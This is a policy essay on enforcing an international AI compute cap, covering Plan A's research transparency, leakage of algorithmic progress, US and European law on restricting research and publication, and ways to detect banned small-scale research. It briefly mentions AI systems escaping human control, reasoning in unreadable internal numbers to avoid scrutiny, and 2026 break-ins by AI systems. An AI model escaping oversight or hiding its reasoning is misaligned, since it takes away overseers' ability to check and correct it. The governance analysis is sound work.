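Plan A separates the data centres that serve customers from those that do research. The customer centres would run only approved models, and what users typed would not be made public. All frontier training runs and experiments would take place in the research centres, where American and Chinese auditors would check that companies logged their work. Anyone could request the code, the prompts or the written reasoning of the AI systems there. Members of the public could also buy compute in these centres and run experiments on half-trained models.

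Model parameters and some datasets would stay locked inside. To protect them, Plan A limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and copies all of it to a public database. At that rate, ten megabytes of training code would leave in ten seconds. A thief with the whole connection would need almost 12 days to send a one-terabyte model, and would have to disguise it as ordinary traffic because the public could see it. A thief who could secretly use a thousandth of the connection would need about 32 years. The limit can therefore protect models but not algorithms, which the AI Futures Project doesn't intend it to protect.

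Governments would hold back algorithmic progress partly by banning particular methods. The AI Futures Project describes a 2031 scenario in which a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI system learn on the job from little data. Outsiders quickly notice the work, and a public argument follows. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because a system that keeps learning could pick up abilities that nobody had tested. After shouting and bargaining, the two presidents agree to ban it in both countries.

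Governments would also encourage companies to improve their models mainly through larger training runs. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says the United States and China would set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. Regulators would favour algorithmic improvements that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks or software designed for particular chips.

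Openness is also meant to weaken the incentive to search for better algorithms. Companies now compete partly through secret methods, but a method everyone can see gives nobody a lasting advantage. For example, a company might research models that reason in unreadable internal numbers because it fears a rival is already doing so. Under Plan A, it could check whether the rival was, and it would have to share any benefit of its own research with its rivals.

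This incentive could be weak. The first company to use a method might still profit before others caught up, and researchers make faster progress when they can read one another's work. Openness could therefore speed up algorithmic progress unless governments used their power to ban methods. Plan A is better understood as a case-by-case government restriction on research than as an alternative to one. It also leaves a large gap, because a professor who found a far more efficient algorithm on a small cluster could publish it before any regulator had assessed it.

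### Cotra's case for openness

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) gives a practical argument for Plan A's approach. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which had just spent months assessing the risk that AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta could escape human control. METR's staff had to justify every question in advance by linking it clearly to that risk. They could ask whether a company's models reasoned in unreadable numbers, but not for a detailed description of how the company trained them. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove information before publication. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When more people joined, they raised many points that the group had missed.

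Cotra argues that full transparency would let outside scientists look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Rules could also be simpler, because outsiders could see whether a company was using a practice that everyone agreed was dangerous, and researchers at rival companies would have the skill and the motive to complain. Cotra accepts that full transparency would destroy very valuable trade secrets and give up much of the American lead over China. She expects governments to settle for a more limited system of outside audits, which METR is trying to develop.

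Cotra's argument for openness is mainly about judging whether AI systems are safe, but openness would also help an authority that lowers its compute cap as algorithms improve. Its staff could read the training code and test a new method before anyone used it in a large run. The AI Futures Project adds that public logs would make it harder to hide an illegal training run in a legal data centre, because the cheater could not predict which analyses outsiders would try.

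Governments could get some of these benefits without publishing the research. Auditors would see it and release only approved reports, an approach the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls filtered transparency. The AI Futures Project worries that a few overworked auditors would be easier to fool than the whole world, and that regulators would end up relying on experts employed by the companies they regulate. This objection is strong when auditors must judge whether an AI system can be trusted, but weaker when they must measure how much compute a method saves, since a modest team with the code and enough chips could do that.

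### What reaches a secret project

The obvious objection to openness is that it gives new algorithms to anyone training a model in secret. The AI Futures Project has very roughly estimated the share of algorithmic progress that would leak under each design. It says its members are not security experts and invites better forecasts.

If a secret project receives a share $f$ of the progress, and does no research of its own, the compute it needs falls by a factor of $g^f$ a year instead of $g$. The life of the cap is then

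$$t = \frac{\ln(C^*/C)}{f \ln g}$$

| Design | Who can see new methods | Share that leaks | 16-chip cluster sufficient after, at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% | 8.4 years |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors, who sometimes leave the site | 47% | 12 years |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors, who may not leave or communicate | 14% | 40 years |

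Even under full transparency, less than 100% of the progress leaks, because some of it consists of datasets too large to get out. The 40 years in the last row depend on confining researchers to a data centre, and even a secret project with modest talent would discover some methods itself. Ordinary publication control is weaker than filtered transparency because researchers would go home every evening. If the estimates are right, between 47% and 67% of the progress would leak under it, so it would protect a cap only somewhat better than publishing everything.

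The last column also assumes that algorithms improve equally fast under all three designs, which is what the AI Futures Project disputes. Write $f_o$ and $g_o$ for the leak and the rate of progress under openness, and $f_s$ and $g_s$ for the same quantities under secrecy. Openness makes the cap last longer if

$$f_o \ln g_o < f_s \ln g_s$$

If progress under filtered transparency is 3× a year, openness does better than filtered transparency only if it holds progress below about 2.2× a year. To do better than algorithmic security, it would have to hold progress below about 1.3×. A mixture of bans and weaker incentives might hold progress below 2.2×, but holding it below 1.3× would take something close to a general research ban.

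The secret project that worries the AI Futures Project is much larger than 16 chips. One of its members, replying to a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of reactions, estimated that a well-prepared project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. If algorithms improved threefold a year and 67% of that progress leaked, the project would make up for its shortage of compute in about 4.6 years. Plan A therefore requires algorithms to improve more slowly than they have historically. The member also put the chance that such a project would secretly build AI better than top human experts before 2040 at about 10%, and the chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then at about 50%. Those estimates help explain why the AI Futures Project worries more about bad regulation than about leaks, although a collapse would also release the overhang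 of banned methods.

Forethought's Tom Davidson objects that openness would let China catch up with the United States in algorithms, so China would be better placed to win a race if the deal failed. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If so, the United States would lose less of its lead under Plan A than it seems. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

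The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban, so governments would simply bargain, each with the power to wreck the other's economy. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still considered this one an improvement on the present. For a compute cap, the delay before a ban matters as much as the bargaining. In the continual-learning example, the whole world knows about the research before the presidents speak. Their ban can keep the method out of monitored data centres, but a secret project could still use it.

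### When secrecy or openness is better for a cap

The choice depends partly on the methods involved. A compact method that works in small models is the best candidate for secrecy, because anyone with a few chips could use it. Publishing a method that depends on large scale is less risky, because someone with 16 chips would gain little from it. Reviewers could hold back the compact methods and release the rest.

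The choice also depends on who is likely to break the cap. If the main danger is a government cheating in a large data centre, public logs help to expose it, and secrecy would do little to stop a state with good spies. If the danger is a small group with a hidden cluster, there are no logs to read, and published methods would help the group. An extreme breakthrough would be a problem under either policy. If someone found a method that made superintelligence possible on a few dozen chips and it became public, the cap would fail at once. If only the American and Chinese governments knew the method, each could use it in secret and would have reason to fear that the other already had.

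Governments that are unsure whether to allow publication have a reason to start with secrecy, because publication can't be undone. This argument is good for individual methods but weaker for whole research programmes, where secrecy could let a company make dangerous progress that outsiders would otherwise have noticed.

Under a strict halt, governments would have less need for openness. The AI Futures Project notes that they could enforce a ban on compute-intensive AI research by requiring companies to declare their chips and admit inspectors, without needing to see anyone's algorithms. Efficiency gains would then come mainly from small experiments and theory. If governments left that work legal, reviewing it before publication could at least slow the spread of its results to hidden clusters.

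## Free speech and academic freedom

Whether a restriction on AI research is lawful depends heavily on which part of a researcher's work it covers. In the United States, the government has the most freedom to restrict experiments and the least to restrict publication and teaching. American courts distrust a requirement to get government approval before publishing more than almost any other form of government control. They would object far less to a limit on training runs, even if it had the same purpose. German and European Union law protects research more explicitly, but lets legislators weigh that freedom against other interests, including the protection of people's lives.

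### From experiment to lecture

A state could try to forbid a researcher from testing a new training method on a few chips, writing a program for it, publishing a paper about it or teaching it to students.

US law treats experiments mainly as conduct rather than as speech protected by the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has never recognised a separate right to carry out experiments, and governments already license work with dangerous germs and radioactive materials. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how US courts might treat limits on AI, Mark and Scher also expect the Constitution's general protection of liberty to cause few problems. MIRI, which supervised the study, calls it a starting point because law is outside its team's expertise (MIRI's page for the current version, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, 2025).

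A ban on small experiments is easier to challenge on free speech grounds than a limit on large training runs. When a rule restricts conduct and speech together, the Supreme Court's usual test requires the government to have a reason unrelated to suppressing expression. For large runs, the government can cite the danger of the systems they may produce. Small experiments are usually harmless except for what people learn from them, so a lawyer could argue that a ban on them is meant to stop people from learning something and therefore fails the test.

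Companies are also arguing that the First Amendment protects AI training. xAI sued Colorado in 2026, arguing that the state's AI law violates free speech by pressuring developers to change how they train their models, according to R Street's *AI, free speech, and America’s real advantage over China*. If courts agreed, the government might have to justify some limits on training as limits on speech.

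Publishing a paper and teaching are ordinary speech, while code falls between speech and conduct. In 1967 the Supreme Court called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment". But teaching can lose protection if it helps a particular enemy. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. Mark and Scher point out that the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. But the ban left people free to speak independently of those groups. By analogy, Congress could more easily forbid tutoring the staff of a listed secret AI project than forbid a university course.

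### The hydrogen bomb article

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and later courts have used those words as a test.

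In 1979, the government persuaded a judge that it had met this test. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together without access to secret documents. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the trial judge ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts. He accepted that nobody could build the bomb from the article alone, because building one takes a large industry and many scientists, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and finish sooner.

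Warren described a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes the court could make, because a court could later correct a wrongful ban but nobody could undo a nuclear war.

The decision is a weak precedent because no appeals court decided whether Warren was right. The magazine soon asked the court to lift the order, arguing that the article's three key concepts were already public, according to a later ruling in the case, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* reports that the government dropped the case after other newspapers published the secret, and that the magazine printed the article that November.

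Warren relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule, which makes new information about nuclear weapons secret automatically. The rule covers private researchers who have never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Warren found it clear enough to apply to Morland's article. Mark and Scher consider the Act a usable model for classifying AI research, but courts have hardly tested it. Prosecutors seldom bring such cases, partly because a trial might reveal more secrets.

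### When code counts as speech

The main cases on publishing code began with encryption, which the US government once controlled as a weapon. In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, that he needed a licence to publish it. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him, holding that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas. It also said a rule requiring mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations would face the same scrutiny.

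This ruling has no force as precedent. The court's chief judge withdrew it that September so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (Hug 1999). The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. Mark and Scher also misdescribe the ruling when they write that the court denied protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. The panel expressed no opinion on object code because the case did not involve any.

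The decision in a similar case, *Junger v. Daley*, still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and law. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing code but required a licence for the electronic version. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas (Martin, 2000). It added that national security can outweigh this protection, but only if the government shows that the harm is real, "not merely conjectural". The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the licensing rules were valid. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) had argued in the case that code is most clearly protected when scholars use it to communicate.

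*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful to a government that wants to restrict code. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked DVDs for copying. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order to take the program down. The order targeted what the program made a computer do, which is easier for a government to justify than targeting the ideas the program might convey to a reader.

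The reasoning in *Corley* fits training code less well than it fits the DVD program, which anyone with a home computer could use after a single click. Training code produces a dangerous system only if someone also has the data and enough chips, so the link between publication and harm is weaker. The link would be stronger for a method that worked on a 16-chip cluster.

A paper that describes the method in words and equations cannot be run as a program, so *Corley* gives little support for suppressing it. If a government could restrict only the code, it would gain little, because a skilled programmer or an AI system could often write the code from the paper.

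Several lawyers put model parameters, or weights, in the less protected category. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) argue that weights are mainly functional and that people don't use them to communicate, so sharing them is conduct rather than speech. Digital-rights groups and academics disagree, warning in a comment quoted by Lawfare that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The Supreme Court has not settled the question. Trevino and Nikolich have the better argument about a file of a trillion numbers that nobody reads, but it would not extend to a paper explaining how a company trained the model.

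### The exemption for fundamental research

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985, states that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish. If national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the work instead of imposing looser restrictions.

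NSDD-189 gives universities less protection than it seems to. It is a presidential policy, so a later president could withdraw it, and it allows restrictions that Congress has enacted. It covers only federally funded research and excludes companies' proprietary work.

The export-control exemption for university research follows the same idea, but it generally ends if researchers accept limits on publication. If they agree to let officials veto papers, their research could fall under export controls, and a professor might then need a licence to discuss it with a foreign student. The government has also excluded encryption software from exemptions that covered other software, which is how Bernstein's dispute arose. It could do the same for training methods, but would likely face similar lawsuits.

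### A training method in court

Suppose Congress made it a crime to publish any method that cuts training compute at least threefold, and the government asked a judge to block publication of a paper describing one. In the earlier example, such a method shortens the time the cap remains effective by about a year. Warren's reasoning might support an injunction, since he thought a few years could matter when the danger was nuclear war. But the government would find it very hard to show that the damage was immediate, as the Pentagon Papers test requires. It would have a much better case if the method made the cap ineffective at once.

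The government would also need evidence that the resulting AI system was dangerous. The destructive power of hydrogen bombs was well known by 1979. In 2025, Mark and Scher thought that courts might reject predictions about superintelligence as speculative. The 2026 break-ins by AI systems make it easier to show that such systems can do harm, but not that publishing one more paper would cause irreparable damage.

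Scher and colleagues point out that governments act against risks far smaller than the 10% chance of human extinction that many experts give. This is a good argument for legislation, but a 10% chance does not show that damage will "surely" result. A court that weighed probability against severity, as Warren did, might accept the argument, but one that applied the 1971 wording literally would not.

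These rules would probably also apply to papers written by AI systems. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the public has a right to receive information regardless of who or what produced it. According to Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), the first court to face the question was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and the case then settled. But a researcher who publishes an AI-written proof under their own name is exercising an ordinary right to publish.

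An international agreement would not remove these obstacles. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court's leading opinion explained that a treaty cannot give the US government powers that the Constitution denies it. US courts could therefore refuse to enforce a publication ban even if the United States had signed an agreement requiring it.

### Vague rules and unlimited discretion

A US court can strike down a law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, or that lets officials enforce it as they please. Judges demand more precision when the law affects speech. In the 1967 case on academic freedom, the Supreme Court struck down New York rules against "seditious" teachers partly because teachers could not tell what they were allowed to say.

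Article VIII of MIRI's draft could face the same objection, because "materially advance" is an imprecise test and officials could change the boundary later. The Atomic Energy Act is also broad, but its phrase "design of atomic weapons" describes a much more recognisable subject. FIRE, an American free-speech group, warns that vague, pre-emptive rules for AI discourage lawful speech. Article VIII would have this effect if cautious universities avoided whole fields because they were unsure which research was restricted.

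A numerical limit would be clearer, but researchers might not know how much a method improves efficiency until they had tested it. Congress could make the limit fairer by punishing only people who continued or published work after they knew, or had good reason to know, that the method exceeded it. Someone who discovered such a method by accident and reported it would not be committing a crime.

The Supreme Court has also required licensing systems that restrain speech to provide a decision within a short, fixed period and prompt review by a court, and has generally put the burden of justifying a refusal on the censor. The encryption rules in Bernstein's case had a 90-day limit, but it stopped applying once officials referred an application to the President, and applicants could not go to court. Under the treaty from If Anyone Builds It, the agency that approves training runs could similarly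 extend its 30-day review without limit, and only governments could appeal. A US court would almost certainly reject such a process for research papers, though it may be acceptable for training runs.

Congress would have to authorise all this explicitly, because recent Supreme Court decisions stop agencies from claiming major new powers under old laws. Even then, an agency would be slow to act. According to Mark and Scher, a significant regulation can take up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review. That is about as long as the compute requirement has historically taken to halve. A precise rule could therefore be out of date when it took effect, while a rule flexible enough to last might be too vague. Congress could allow faster procedures, but the rules would still be subject to the First Amendment.

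### European and international law

Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, requires states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Under Article 4, a state may limit the Covenant's rights only by law, only in ways compatible with the nature of those rights, and solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The UN committee that interprets the treaty said in 2020 that states should choose the least restrictive measure that works. China is a party to the Covenant. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. The committee cannot strike down national laws.

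Stronger courts enforce EU law. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and that academic freedom must be respected. Article 52(1) permits limits set by law if they preserve the essence of the right, are necessary and proportionate, and either serve a genuine public interest or protect other people's rights. In 2020 the EU's highest court relied partly on Article 13 when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had pushed a university to move most of its teaching abroad. The Charter binds member states only when they apply EU law, but an EU regulation on AI research would have to comply with it.

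Article 5(3) of Germany's constitution declares research and teaching free and lists no grounds for limiting them. The Federal Constitutional Court still allows limits that protect other constitutional values, such as life and health, if the legislature balances those values fairly against research freedom. In 2010 it upheld strict rules on genetically modified organisms, including those used in research, and accepted that lawmakers could take precautions while the science was unsettled. German law also criminalizes some experiments on human embryos.

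A European government could therefore defend a precautionary ban on some AI experiments without proving that disaster was certain, but it would have to explain why milder measures were not enough. If lowering the compute cap could hold AI capability steady for five years, a general research ban during that period would be hard to justify as necessary. The government would have a stronger case once the alternative to a ban was inspecting ordinary computers.

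### The case for free inquiry

The objection of principle applies whatever a country's constitution says. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who silence an opinion assume they cannot be wrong. Scientists find mistakes by repeating and criticising one another's work. If officials overestimated the danger of a training method, the people best able to correct them would be forbidden to study it. The Soviet Union suppressed genetics in 1948 in favour of a false theory of heredity, and its biologists could not openly correct the error for years. Restricting efficiency research would not require officials to endorse a false theory, but it could also allow their misjudgements to last.

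Control over research also gives officials power over their critics. The judges in Bernstein's case cited evidence that software companies kept quiet about the licensing system because they depended on the officials who ran it. AI companies and universities would have the same reason to keep quiet if one office could stop their work.

Warren answered a version of this objection by finding that citizens could debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build a bomb. His reasoning applies less well to AI, because citizens deciding whether to support a research ban need to know how fast algorithms are improving, and much of the evidence is in the papers that a ban would hide. An authority could publish the overall rate and keep the methods secret, but outsiders could not check its figure.

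Defenders of a restriction reply that a grave and irreversible danger justifies a narrow exception. Physicists accepted this in 1940, before any law required it, when Leo Szilard and others withheld results that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to a history that Mark and Scher quote, German scientists got that measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Voluntary restraint raises no free-speech problem, but it works only if nearly everyone who makes the discovery agrees to withhold it.

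The *Progressive* case gives some support to both sides. Few countries have built hydrogen bombs since the magazine published Morland's article, which suggests that they lacked factories and materials more than information. If chips are the main constraint on AI in the same way, publication may matter less than defenders of restrictions fear. But a better training method reduces the number of chips needed, while Morland's article left the industry needed to build a bomb unchanged.

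Defenders of restrictions also reply that a state can regulate conduct without censoring ideas. This is their strongest reply in the case of companies, because a laboratory that keeps its methods secret does not expose them to public criticism, and stopping its experiments therefore takes little away from open debate. A professor who wants to publish has a much stronger claim to free inquiry than such a company does.

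### The safest and riskiest restrictions

The easiest way for a government to restrict research is to stop funding it. In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous, without banning the experiments or censoring anyone. It lifted the pause three years later.

Reporting duties are more open to free speech challenges than they appear. A California law requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data, and xAI challenged it as compelled speech. According to LawAI, the judge declined to suspend the law but thought xAI might still win. Lawfare says disclosure rules are harder to defend partly because of a 2018 Supreme Court decision. A requirement to report confidentially to inspectors would probably be easier to defend, because the company would not have to address the public.

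| Restriction | United States | EU and Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw public funding | Strong | Strong for individual grants |
| Limit large training runs | Strong, unless courts treat training as speech | Strong if proportionate |
| Require confidential reports | Fairly strong | Fairly strong |
| Ban small experiments | Uncertain, because the danger lies in what people learn | Needs proof that milder measures would fail |
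| Restrict the release of code or weights | Uncertain, and stronger for weights | Possible if proportionate |
| Keep one specified method secret | Weak unless the danger is immediate | Possible in a serious case |
| License all papers on AI training | Very weak | Weak |
| Ban teaching a method | Very weak, except as help to a listed group | Weak |

A US law would have a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge if it limited training runs, required confidential reports of large efficiency gains, made the government go to court to suppress a particular paper, and did not restrict theory or teaching. Such a law would restrain companies that need large runs, but it would do little to stop a professor from publishing an efficient method.

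## Detecting and enforcing a ban on small-scale research

Even if courts upheld a ban on research, the government would still have to detect violations. Inspectors who enforce a compute cap can look for chips, but much algorithmic research needs only a few chips, or none, so the government would rarely catch a careful violator. A ban could still slow the research a great deal, because most researchers depend on salaries, grants and publication, and would stop if the work became illegal.

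### What inspectors can and cannot see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a hidden data centre must be to escape detection. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so satellites can usually spot it. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container and draw as much power as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less compute, the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. They leave open how far a research ban could slow the fall in required compute.

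Research is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban. Scher notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. But theoretical work may need only paper, and researchers developed about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue with fewer than eight H100s. Scher considers clusters that small effectively undetectable.

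One advantage for investigators is that researchers usually keep notes, code and records of their experiments. A search of a suspect's computers would probably find some of these, but investigators would first have to identify the suspect.

### Article IX and the people it would watch

Article IX of MIRI's draft agreement is meant to detect violations by monitoring researchers. Each government would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers whose work borders on restricted topics, tells them the limits and penalises those who exceed them. The international Research Controls division could also use interviews, employment tracking and auditors inside companies.

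American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted topics or who now work on related ones. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective and note that both have strong precedents. But the draft lets a researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. If that government is running a secret project, few researchers will reveal it in front of its officials. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests having employees visit a building that the inspecting side controls, and making every visit the same length so that nobody can tell who had something to report.

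Employment tracking could reveal a large secret project, because dozens of well-known researchers leaving their jobs without explanation would be hard to miss, but it would not detect research that people do in their spare time. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills. The MIRI Technical Governance Team similarly proposes funding positions in safer research for AI developers, which would also make those developers more expensive for other countries to hire.

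The auditors would come from the United States and China and work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. US regulators have had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further by proposing that American and Chinese inspectors be able to read companies' messages, code and experiment logs. It points out that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors with that much access would probably notice a research programme, but probably not an idea that two engineers discussed only in person. They would also see only the companies they were assigned to.

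Researchers would report accidental discoveries through secure channels to the Research Controls division. Every member country has a representative there, so reporting a dangerous method could reveal it to a government that wanted to cheat.

Article X protects whistleblowers and their relatives, cancels any confidentiality contract that would prevent a report, and requires governments to offer asylum. Scher suggests adding financial rewards and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues warn that governments might see such rewards as paying their citizens to defect. Informants also need to know what counts as a violation, which is difficult when the boundary of restricted research is vague and can change.

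Whistleblowers can expose a project only if it has enough members that one of them might have doubts and report it. A secret laboratory with 200 employees faces that risk, but a person working alone has no colleagues who could report the work.

### Checking the training runs

The draft's list of approved methods would also expose some banned research without anyone watching researchers, because an unlisted method in a training run would be suspicious. Before any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, the developer would have to hand over all the training code and data, and both an American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve the run in writing.

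Scher considers this one of the most useful checks. People who develop a method on a small hidden cluster will want to apply it on a large one, and most large clusters would be under inspection. AI systems could do much of the code review and report only suspected violations, which would help protect trade secrets.

The check would catch few careful violators, because they would keep their new methods out of inspected runs, but it would deny them the use of large clusters. Under the draft's limits, that matters less than it seems, because sixteen unmonitored H100s can perform about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in a year, a fifth of the largest legal run. At the historical rate of progress, better algorithms would make up that difference in about a year and a half.

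Inspectors could also miss an improvement in the training data, because the code can look ordinary even when a company trains on text written by a better model. Scher says that methods for proving which data went into a model are not ready for use. Inspectors could instead test finished models and investigate any that were more capable than expected for the compute used to train them. But nobody can yet predict capability from compute accurately, so a surprising score would only be a reason to look further.

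### How many people would have to be watched

Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups. The last column compares these groups with the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, which records whether each came from a company or a university.

| Group | Rough number | Basis | Share of the 36 innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | An Amazon research head would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute for a frontier model | Unknown |
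| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | Six models' contributor lists add up to 2,708 names, and some companies publish no list | Most of the 29 from companies |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | Attendance estimates, which include company staff | Probably most of the 7 from universities |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of AI software sites and students of online courses | None from outside companies and universities |

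These shares are only a rough guide to who produces progress, and they probably overstate the universities' part because the catalogue leaves out companies' secret methods. Suppose that progress is 3× a year and that each group's share of the innovations equals its share of the exponential growth rate. Progress would then fall to about 1.2× a year if governments stopped all company research but no university research, and to 2.4× if they did the reverse.

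Companies are therefore the obvious place to start, and they are also easier to monitor. Suppose each person needs two interviews a year and each interview takes an official one day, including preparation. Interviewing 5,000 people would then require about 45 officials, 70,000 people about 640, and 10 million people about 90,000.

Watching only the few hundred critical people would cost even less, but that estimate comes from a remark about who could be trusted to spend a huge amount of compute on a frontier model. A compute cap would make that skill much less useful. Inventing a method that works on 16 chips takes different abilities, and more people probably have them. Five of the seven university innovations came from experiments on hardware slower than three H100s. Two of the 36 innovations came from single-author papers, though both authors worked for companies.

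### Four kinds of violator

In the earlier example, a dangerous system takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train with today's methods. The value of a violator's research depends mostly on how much of that compute the violator can supply.

A lone researcher working at home would be almost impossible to catch without a confession, a tip-off or an online post, but would seldom achieve much. A gaming computer with a tenth of the speed of an H100 performs about $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in a year, so its owner would need methods 80,000 times as efficient as today's. Even with 16 H100s, the researcher would need a gain of about 500×, which would take the whole field almost six years at the historical rate. The main exception would be a new kind of AI that needed hardly any compute. Scher expects isolated researchers to make progress slowly, or through such a new paradigm, if at all.

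University groups are much easier to detect because they have students, grants and shared computers, and because academics want to publish. Officials could find many violations by reading new papers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors the scientific literature on nuclear technology. But by the time an official reads about a published method, it is available to everyone. The group itself could do little with the method without a large training run, but anyone with a hidden cluster could use it. The threat of a penalty therefore has to deter academics before they publish, and it probably would deter most of them, since they would lose their jobs over a paper that no journal would accept.

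A company in a country outside the agreement would not be audited or required to answer questions. Intelligence agencies could track its hiring, chip purchases and products. Member countries could refuse to sell it chips and forbid their own citizens to help it, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to continue banned work. The team thinks a country with little compute would need many years of research to offset the members' advantage in chips, but the time needed depends on how many chips the country already has. With 1,000 H100s running for a year, the company would need an efficiency gain of only 8×, which takes less than two years at the historical rate. If efficiency improved by 1.5× a year, it would take about five years. A ban in member countries would help by leaving the company fewer discoveries to copy.

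Secret state programmes are the most dangerous case and the one Article IX is least suited to. The state can choose loyal staff, oversee their interviews and prosecute informants. Other countries could ask for a challenge inspection, which gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But under the draft, every member of the Executive Council has to agree, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Detection would then depend on foreign intelligence and defectors.

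Such a programme might not need better algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and they estimate that about a million AI chips worldwide may be unaccounted for. 10,000 H100s could train the example system in a year with today's methods, and only finding the chips would stop that. If the system needed much more compute, the state would need better algorithms, but it could employ its own researchers to look for them.

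### What an imperfect ban could achieve

Defenders of a ban reply that it doesn't have to catch every violator. Someone with a small hidden cluster depends on methods that thousands of other people discover and share. If most of those people stop, the violator has far less to work with, even if nobody finds the cluster.

Scher guesses that a ban would cut total research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, because people avoid prison, investors avoid legal risk, and the work would lose its prestige. He calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

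The erosion formula shows what a slower rate is worth. If the ban cuts progress from 3× to 1.5× a year, every waiting time grows by the same factor:

$$\frac{t_{\text{ban}}}{t_{\text{no ban}}} = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 1.5} \approx 2.7$$

In the example, a 16-chip cluster would become sufficient after about 15 years instead of 5.7, and the largest legal run after 11 years instead of 4.2. If unrestricted progress is 10× a year, a ban that slows it by the same proportion would cut it to about 2.3× a year, and the 16-chip cluster would become sufficient after 7.3 years instead of 2.7.

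How much effort has to disappear for this to happen depends on how strongly progress responds to effort. Suppose a share $s$ of the effort remains, and the exponential rate of progress is multiplied by $s^{\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is 1, halving the effort halves the rate. A lower $\lambda$ means that researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way, so losing some of them matters less. The new yearly factor is

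$$g_{\text{ban}} = g^{\,s^{\lambda}}$$

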